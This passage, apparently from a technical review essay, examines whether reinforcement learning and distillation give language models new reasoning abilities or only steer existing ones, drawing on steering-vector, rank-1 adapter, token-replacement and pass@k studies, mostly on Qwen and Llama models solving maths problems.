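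where $v_c$ is the vector for that category.

5. The base model finishes its computation from $h'$ and writes a token, which joins the prefix of both models.

In the apple example, a vector for checking might make the base model write "Wait" after "3 left.", but the base model would still have to work out what to check.

One published example asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B failed without steering. With steering at about 12% of positions, it first got 1, wrote that this looked too low, and then tried $a = 8$, $b = -8$, $c = 1$, which gives the correct answer, 17. It did not prove that 17 was the maximum. A handful of fixed steering directions could hardly have supplied these coefficients, so the base model probably computed or memorized them.

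### RL-trained and distilled models

The revised study covers nine pairs of base and reasoning-trained models. Four of the trained models are from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Another four are DeepSeek's distilled models. The ninth is QwQ-32B, which was trained with both reinforcement learning and distillation.

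Steering recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap for the four RL-trained pairs and about 11% for the four distilled pairs. It affected 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL-trained pairs and 12% to 24% in the distilled pairs. This matches the earlier finding that supervised training changes more output tokens, and the lower recovery shows that those changes are also harder to reproduce by steering.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes independent evidence for such a contrast from Park and colleagues, who traced which parts of a network contribute to its reasoning. They found that supervised training and distillation activated many new attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, while GRPO activated far fewer.

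The October 2025 version couldn't make this comparison. It had the same four distilled pairs and QwQ-32B, which it treated as an RL-trained model. Its headline figure, a 91% recovery rate on MATH-500, came from QwQ-32B, so it was weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone. The distilled pairs' recovery rates on GSM8K and MATH-500 averaged about 42% in that version, almost four times the revised figure.

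The method changed between the October version and the revised one. The October prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, while the revised prompt only includes an instruction to answer the question. The October method also tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the trained model assigned the highest probability, so the trained model influenced which tokens were produced as well as when steering was applied. The revised method uses the small network to set the strength.

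### What the controls test

The October version also used a general vector, trained on random samples of the trained model's text. Controls with QwQ-32B on MATH-500 show how much this vector did by itself:

| Steering applied to Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and a randomly chosen category | 77.8% | 63% |
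| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and the right category | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 100% |

A single direction, the same for every problem, closed more than half the gap, much as the opening "Alright" recovered part of the gain in another model. Choosing the right category closed about another third. Random categories and random directions added almost nothing, so the category vectors seem to contain something specific.

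The control with random categories doesn't isolate timing because it changes which behaviour the base model receives, though Venhoff and colleagues took its result as evidence that timing is crucial. The revised version includes a control with random positions, which tests that claim more directly. But at most of those positions, steering would have little to correct, as with random token replacement.

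They also argued that 15 vectors contain too little information to dictate the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true of the vectors alone, but the trained model also chooses among 15 categories at every steered position. Each choice can convey up to 3.9 bits, so 60 steered positions could convey over 200 bits about a problem. The small number of vectors therefore doesn't rule out the trained model passing on answers through these choices, though there is no sign that it does.

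### Steering without a trained model

A vector that stays the same at every position avoids this problem. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector to each layer of a model and trained only those vectors by reinforcement learning. No second model ran during generation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

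| Model | Test | Before | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

In each row, the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of problem. The vectors recovered at least 80% of the gain from training all the weights.

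The starting scores of about 1% mean that much of the gain in the base models came from getting them to answer in the required form. In the October study by Venhoff and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8% on MATH-500 with no steering and a prompt that asked for steps. Reinforcement learning raised it to about the same score here. The GSM8K result is harder to explain this way, since the same prompt gave 37.8% on that benchmark. The results for the instruction-tuned model are also harder to explain this way, because it started from reasonable scores.

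In the follow-up *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training. No later layer could process it, so it could only make some tokens more likely than others. It mainly made the response start with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt of the unmodified base model gave about three quarters of the vector's gain, or more than a third of the gain from full training. A vector one layer earlier did more. It also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may have kept the model from finishing too soon.

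A successful steering vector may trigger a complex behaviour or just supply a good first word. Concluding from successful steering that the base model already had the mechanism also requires an assumption, stated explicitly by Sinii and colleagues, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. This is plausible for a constant vector but less certain for the method of Venhoff and colleagues, whose strength network has many trained weights and responds to the base model's activations at each position.

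### A signal that the base model doesn't act on

A more specific test concerns backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction that precedes it in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of that model. They had 300 solutions by the distilled model and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. The base model then read the same solutions. The researchers averaged its activations at layer 10 over tokens 13 to 8 places before each backtrack, and subtracted the overall average:

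$$v = \text{mean activation before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

These tokens usually fall at the start of the preceding sentence, so the direction can't just encode the word "Wait". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) computes its self-reflection vector with the same subtraction of averages, but at the token that starts the reflection. Ward and colleagues found that the earlier tokens gave a more effective vector.

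Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it backtrack much more. A direction computed from the distilled model's activations had a similar effect and pointed much the same way (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means identical directions). Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The base model therefore seems to represent something that tends to come before a change of course, and supervised training seems to have connected it to a response. Steering induced backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model, although *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* cites this study as evidence that steering can induce backtracking in base models.

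The negative result is also limited because the researchers measured backtracking by how often a model wrote "wait" or "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered in other words would have scored zero. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the direction did, so that model is easy to push into writing it.

The direction also does not reliably control backtracking. It is active throughout ordinary text, including many places where no backtracking follows, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues tested whether it represents uncertainty, but they call those results inconclusive in a forum summary. They studied only this pair of models.

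### Small adapters and supervised training

If supervised training installs large new mechanisms, a very small change to the model shouldn't be able to replace it. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested this with the simplest possible adapter. A weight matrix $W$ normally turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. A rank-1 adapter leaves $W$ fixed and adds a single direction $b$:

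$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

The number $a \cdot x$ measures how strongly the input matches a learned pattern $a$, and sets how much of $b$ to add. Each adapter therefore acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The researchers put one on each of 448 matrices in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which increased the number of weights by less than 0.03%. They trained the adapters on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and compared the result with a model whose weights were all trained on the same data.

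| Test | Before | Rank-1 adapters | All weights | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

This complicates the idea that supervised training has to teach a model how to reason, because the adapters learned entirely from a teacher's text. But the model had already been through instruction tuning, and the adapters were trained on only 1,000 solutions, far fewer than DeepSeek used for its own distilled models. Ward and colleagues say that training on more data would probably create circuits that their adapters lack.

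Removing all the attention adapters lowered performance, but the model still did better than before training. Removing the adapters in the other main type of layer, the multi-layer perceptrons that process each position separately, lowered performance much more. New attention behaviour therefore can't account for most of this model's gain.

When used as steering vectors outside the adapters, the directions had little effect until the researchers made them over 50 times as strong as usual. The model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait". What triggers a direction may matter as much as the direction itself.

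### Why Llama resists steering but not token replacement

In one study, steering recovers almost none of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. But for the same two models, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports a recovery rate of about 91% when the distilled model supplies about 20% of the tokens.

Part of the contrast comes from the measure, since the 91% is for pass@8. But the difference remains large when both studies are scored by accuracy on MATH-500:

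| Intervention | Tokens affected | Base accuracy | Accuracy after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, October version | 15.8% | 27.8% | 29.6% | 3.5% |
| Token replacement | about 3% | 6.0% | 19.4% | 17% |
| Token replacement | about 12% | 6.0% | 55.5% | 61% |
| Token replacement | about 20% | 6.0% | 74.6% | 85% |

The shares for token replacement are averages over six tests. The base model's lower starting score in that study doesn't explain the difference, because replacing 12% of tokens would still recover about 47% of the gap if the gap were measured from 27.8%.

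A more likely explanation is that replacing a token can convey more information than adding a steering vector. If the base model is about to write a wrong number, the distilled model can supply the right one, which then stays in the text for every later step. A vector for "Arithmetic Computation" can make a calculation more likely, but it is the same vector whether the correct result is 6 or 60. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to about 17 bits, more than four times as much as a choice among 15 categories. Replacement also determines the token, while a steered base model can still produce a bad one.

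Token replacement can therefore succeed even if the base model lacks some of the skills involved, and steering can fail because nobody has found the right vectors for skills the model does have.

The reinforcement learning results suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning mechanisms. In the study by Sinii and colleagues, training all of Llama's weights by reinforcement learning reached only 27.4% on MATH-500, while the distilled model scores about 80%. That training run was modest, but a gap of over 50 points makes it likely that distillation did more than teach Llama when to use its existing skills.

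### When and how

These findings fit the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use its skills, while supervised training teaches it how to carry them out. One of these claims has better support than the other.

The claim about reinforcement learning rests on successful steering experiments. Small additions recovered most of the gain in four Qwen2.5 models, and constant vectors did the same without a trained model running alongside. Both results come mostly from mathematics, and the quarter of the gap that steering did not close could include new skills.

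The claim about supervised training relies on steering having failed, but Venhoff and colleagues warn that the low recovery may reflect poorly optimised vectors. Several details support that warning. The same distilled pairs had much higher recovery rates under the October method. The vectors were also trained on only the first 2,048 tokens of each distilled solution, which could leave out much of the checking and revising in long ones. For the 14B distilled pair, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 used a single category, "Problem Restatement", which is unlikely to help much once a solution is under way.

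The two groups also differ in their base models, because only Qwen2.5-32B appears in both and the distilled group includes Llama and a model specialised in mathematics. A fairer test would train one base model to the same accuracy by each method and give both versions steering vectors from equally long solutions. Replacing the vectors with rank-1 adapters would then help distinguish a lack of skill in the base model from a limitation of constant directions.

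"When" and "how" may also be hard to separate inside a network. The base Llama model contained a signal that comes before backtracking, but the signal didn't trigger backtracking in that model. Connecting the two teaches the model when to backtrack and also completes a mechanism that didn't work before.

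## Does changing few tokens mean that training changed little?

The argument from few changed tokens to shallow training has four steps:

1. After reinforcement learning, the preferred token changes at only a few percent of positions.
2. The new token was usually the base model's second or third choice.
3. When the base model borrows only those tokens, it gains most of the trained model's accuracy.
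4. So the base model already had the abilities, and training only taught it which option to pick.

The observations about tokens and accuracy are well supported, at least in mathematics. The conclusion about abilities needs more evidence, because it concerns what the base model can do alone, and in the replacement experiments it had help from a trained model. *Sparse but Critical* states a mild version of this conclusion, describing RLVR as a targeted refinement that steers the model toward reasoning it could reach without RLVR. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* goes further and calls reasoning improvement "sparse policy selection" rather than learning new capabilities.

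### Matching reinforcement learning for a few dollars

If reinforcement learning only picks among options the base model already considers, a much simpler procedure should work as well. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* tests this with a method called ReasonMaxxer:

1. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 maths problems, and a program grades them. The researchers keep 50 problems that have both right and wrong solutions, which gives 1,000 solutions.
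2. They mark every position where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold. These decision points are the most uncertain few percent of the text.
3. At decision points, training makes the written token more likely if the solution was right and less likely if it was wrong.
4. Everywhere else, a penalty keeps the predictions close to the base model's.

The loss is

$$L = -\operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{D}}\, A \log \pi_t(y_t) \;+\; 0.2 \operatorname*{mean}_{t \notin \mathcal{D}}\, D(p_t\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

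where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of decision points, $A$ the solution's advantage, $y_t$ the written token, $p_t$ the base model's distribution and $\pi_t$ the distribution of the model in training. Training changes only small adapters on the attention layers. Average accuracy over six sets of maths problems, with the cost of training, was:

| Base model | Before training | SimpleRL | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
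|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

The researchers measured ReasonMaxxer's costs but had to estimate several of the others, including all those for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

The 32B row is less convincing than the other two. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024 in this study but 46.2% in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. An unsuitable prompt or a short length limit could cause a gap that large. A similar problem affects Qwen3-4B, where the RL-trained model scored 5.0% on one competition, below its base model's 21.6%. ReasonMaxxer has the higher average for that model, but the RL-trained model scored higher on MATH-500, at 74.6% versus 66.0%.

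ReasonMaxxer is close to one small round of reinforcement learning on a fixed batch, although the researchers call it free of reinforcement learning. It learns from graded attempts and uses GRPO's formula for the advantage. The grades also matter, since Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score rose from 29.8% to 50.2% when it learned from both its correct and wrong solutions, but only to 39.8% when it trained on the correct ones alone.

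The study's other evidence for sparse selection is mixed. One test used greedy decoding and replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but that was guaranteed because the resulting text is the trained model's own output. A more informative test replaced tokens only where the base model was uncertain, leaving any confident disagreements uncorrected. It matched the trained model for one of four pairs and improved on the base model for the others.

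ReasonMaxxer shows that a substantial gain can require very little outside information. A thousand right-or-wrong grades carry at most 1,000 bits, which leaves little room for new mathematical knowledge. But a small amount of information can have a large effect if it changes something the model does at every step. The study reports accuracy per attempt and doesn't test many attempts per problem, so it can't show whether either kind of training made new problems solvable.

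### Small changes multiply

The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of their per-token divergences, averaged over responses, by the chain rule given earlier. So a few changed tokens can add up to a large difference. Suppose a solution depends on 250 particular tokens, about as many as RL-REPLACE borrowed per response, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.3, which is high enough that each could be its second choice. The base model would then write all 250 with probability $0.3^{250}$, or about $10^{-131}$.

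That low probability is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any long text is improbable. If a base model writes 3,000 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-137}$, yet the model produces such responses all the time. A problem also has a huge number of correct solutions, many of which differ only in wording, and the base model can solve it by producing any one of them.

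What matters, then, is the chance of picking any token that keeps the solution on track. Suppose a solution has 250 choices, the model can't recover from a bad one, and the chance of an acceptable token is the same each time:

| Chance of an acceptable token | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 0.99 | 8% |
| 0.995 | 29% |
| 0.999 | 78% |

Moving from 0.99 to 0.995 more than triples accuracy, but the weaker model would already have solved the problem at least once in 74% of sets of sixteen attempts. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 turns a practically impossible problem into one that the model sometimes solves. A token comparison could show equally few changes in both cases, because counting changed tokens doesn't show how many of the alternatives would also have worked.

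Yue and colleagues use a different measure, perplexity, to argue that the base model could already write the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ per token, where $p is the probability the model gives to that token, so it is lower for more predictable text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own lower-perplexity responses.

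But an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones. If a 6,000-token solution contains 30 tokens with a probability of 0.01 and the rest are almost certain, its perplexity is only 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, yet the base model would write that exact solution only about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. Low perplexity therefore shows that most of the text is predictable to the base model, but it doesn't show that the model would reach the solution itself.

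Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, directly tested how accuracy on single steps compounds over several. They invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining two elements, then used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only. The test problems chained two to five operations. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 30% to 70% would raise its chance of getting five steps right from 0.24% to 17%.

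Of the test problems that the untrained models never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models reliably solved 22.6%, meaning that they succeeded in at least an eighth of their attempts. Their average success rate on those problems was about 60%. Wang and colleagues consider this a new capability, even though training only improved steps the models could sometimes do already.

Whether an ability counts as new depends partly on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. On a twenty-step task, however, the same improvement per step would raise the success rate from about one in 30 billion to one in 1,250, and no realistic number of attempts would let the weaker model match the stronger one. Training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at single operations they had previously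 done well.

### When the base model catches up

Pass@k measures what a model can solve, regardless of how it words the solution. Yue and colleagues found that on every maths test, RL-trained models beat their base models at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. They found similar reversals in programming and in maths problems with images, though the starting models in those comparisons had already had other training.

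Average accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. Suppose training raises one problem's success rate from 30% to 90% and lowers another's from 2% to zero. Average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%, while coverage (pass@256) falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Minerva, where more problems had accuracy near 100% after training and more had accuracy of zero.

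Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model didn't preserve coverage. Adding the penalty to GRPO left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved coverage only slightly, so lower randomness explains only part of the lost coverage.

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) dispute that RLVR reduces reasoning capacity. They argue that it encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, which would mean that some of the base model's coverage at large $k$ isn't real ability. But guessing can't explain all of that coverage, because most of the rarely solved problems that Yue and colleagues checked by hand had at least one sound solution, and a program that passes a full set of tests is hard to produce by luck.

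Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked at the variety of solutions. They drew 256 solutions per problem, grouped similar ones, and counted the groups among right and wrong answers. For 1.5B models on AIME 2024, the averages per problem were:

| Model | Groups of correct solutions | Groups of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 |
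| SFT distillation | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| SFT distillation, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 |

Reinforcement learning mainly removed wrong solutions but also removed some correct ones, while distillation added correct ones. The grouping relies on how many short character strings two solutions share, so it partly measures wording. A model that opens every solution the same way would seem less varied even if its methods were just as diverse. Still, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that a distilled 7B model clearly outperformed its base model at every $k$ they plotted.

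### What a hybrid of two models can show

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* adds a complication. It measures pass@k for the base model, the RL-trained model and the RL-REPLACE hybrid on its 120 AIME problems:

| Model size | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.26% | 31.02% | 52.50% | 61.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL-trained | 19.77% | 39.41% | 57.10% | 61.40% |
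| Qwen3-4B | RL-REPLACE | 18.98% | 41.69% | 60.96% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.77% | 38.64% | 58.09% | 68.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-trained | 28.32% | 50.10% | 60.64% | 66.82% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-REPLACE | 27.16% | 51.69% | 64.20% | 72.50% |

At 256 attempts, the 4B base and trained models are nearly tied, differing by about a third of one problem. The hybrid is six points ahead of both. Its lead over the trained model is probably real (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model is less certain (95% interval −0.3 to 10.7).

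The hybrid may lead partly because it keeps more of the base model's variety. In sixteen responses to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. The trained model's choices seem to help more when the openings are more varied, so its own pass@256 understates the value of what it learned.

The hybrid's results can't show that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model lacked. Both models contribute to every response, so when only the hybrid solves a problem, the solution can't be credited to either model alone. The base model might solve the same problem with more attempts. The comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts, although the hybrid runs two models at every step.

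Even with equal totals, the two models may solve different problems. Pooling their attempts would be one way to check. The researchers mixed whole responses, taking 92% from the trained model and 8% from the base model to match the hybrid's pass@1, and got a pass@256 of 61.45%. But only about 20 of the mixture's 256 attempts came from the base model. An equal split would better test whether the two models solve different problems, though it would no longer match the hybrid's accuracy per attempt.

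### Coverage that grows

Some studies find that reinforcement learning makes more problems solvable. The best-known claim comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged training expands a model's reasoning. Matsutani and colleagues point out that ProRL started from a distilled model. Its result therefore concerns reinforcement learning after supervised training, and comparing the final model with the original base model would mix the effects of both.

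In the last row of the table of solution groups, ProRL's 1.5B model has about as many groups of correct solutions on AIME 2024 as the distilled model it started from, and about half as many on AIME 2025 (7.0 instead of 14.4). These counts measure how varied a model's solutions are. They don't rule out gains on other problems, because *ProRL*'s claim is about which problems a model can solve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can raise or lower a model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and an instruction-tuned Gemma model with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems and drew up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its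 pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction in which Qwen's coverage changed on a set of programming contests.

They also had a language model identify the main idea behind each solution, such as exhaustive search. On 240 questions, with sixteen responses per question from each model, the trained Qwen model used fewer approaches per question than the base model (2.66 versus 3.24). Yet 12.7% of its responses used an approach found in none of the base model's sixteen responses to that question. In one programming problem, all sixteen base responses compared every pair of positions directly, while eleven of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

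Sixteen responses are too few to show that an approach is new. If the base model used an approach 5% of the time, 44% of samples of sixteen would not include it. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise coverage at a fixed number of attempts. If training raises the frequency of a strategy that solves a problem from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 on that problem rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. Higher coverage at a fixed $k$ shows that a problem has come within practical reach, but not that the base model had no way to solve it.

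### Learning to combine skills

Invented tasks make it easier to tell whether a skill is new, because researchers can control what the model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model functions that transform strings, then tested whether it could learn to apply one function to the result of another. They concluded that reinforcement learning can teach this as a new skill. In a comment on the work, they say that the gap in pass@k between trained and untrained models widens on difficult problems, even when it shrinks on easy ones.

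Replies in 2026 suggest that the result depends on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain several calculations, each using the previous answer. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five calculations when supervised training had included chains of two. It brought no improvement if supervised training had included only single calculations, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

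In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained only by reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. A supervised warm-up on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy reached 48% after the warm-up and 61% after reinforcement learning. The model trained only by reinforcement learning had twice as many training tokens.

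GRPO's advantage formula explains much of this, since the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Reinforcement learning has trouble building a skill when the model never succeeds, but it can extend one that sometimes works, and the gains can be large. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4B model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% when trained on the separate problems, and a 30B model reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also reports substantial gains from reinforcement learning at several depths, using the string functions of Yuan and colleagues.

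Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not improve performance on combined tasks.

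This seems to conflict with the results on invented symbol systems, where practising single operations was enough to solve chains. The difference may be that those chains repeat one kind of operation, which the models could probably already organise, while a problem that needs two different skills also requires working out how they fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a case in between. On Countdown, trained models could use more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but they remained unreliable on some lopsided expressions.

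A little outside help can also extend the range of ordinary maths problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find those at or just beyond a model's reach. In each of three rounds, the model learned from a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then trained with GRPO. Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also selected its training problems by difficulty and repeated the cycle, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain.

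### Mostly mathematics, mostly Qwen

Most of the evidence for sparse change comes from Qwen models solving maths problems, and Qwen may be unusually easy to improve. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Other model families often gained little from the same rewards. A random reward carries no information about maths, so in those runs the improvement must have come from something Qwen could already do.

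Oertell and colleagues, cited by Matsutani and colleagues, argue that biased updates can sharpen a model's distribution even when rewards are random. Without bias, the effects of random rewards on each token should cancel on average. Clipping in GRPO is one possible source of bias, because it treats likely and unlikely tokens differently.

This weakens the case for a general conclusion either way. If almost any training improves a model, its gain is weak evidence of what models can learn from correct rewards, and the small number of changed tokens may reflect how much suitable mathematics the model had already seen. A base model that has seen little of it may hardly improve. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Mistral-7B's average accuracy was about 5.5% both before and after SimpleRL training. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same maths problems and saw their scores move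 in opposite directions on many other tasks.

The largest models in these comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs were short. Wang, Li and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and Cheng and colleagues for 200. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model, and they suggest that training with several turns of interaction with an outside environment might produce new abilities.

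Agents could behave differently because part of their prefix comes from tools such as search engines and compilers. A search result or an error message can contain facts that neither the base model nor the trained model had. Changing one token to start a search could therefore let a model solve a problem that it couldn't solve from memory in any practical number of attempts. Comparing the two models as agents would require giving them the same tools and checking which problems each can solve, as well as how many of their tokens differ.
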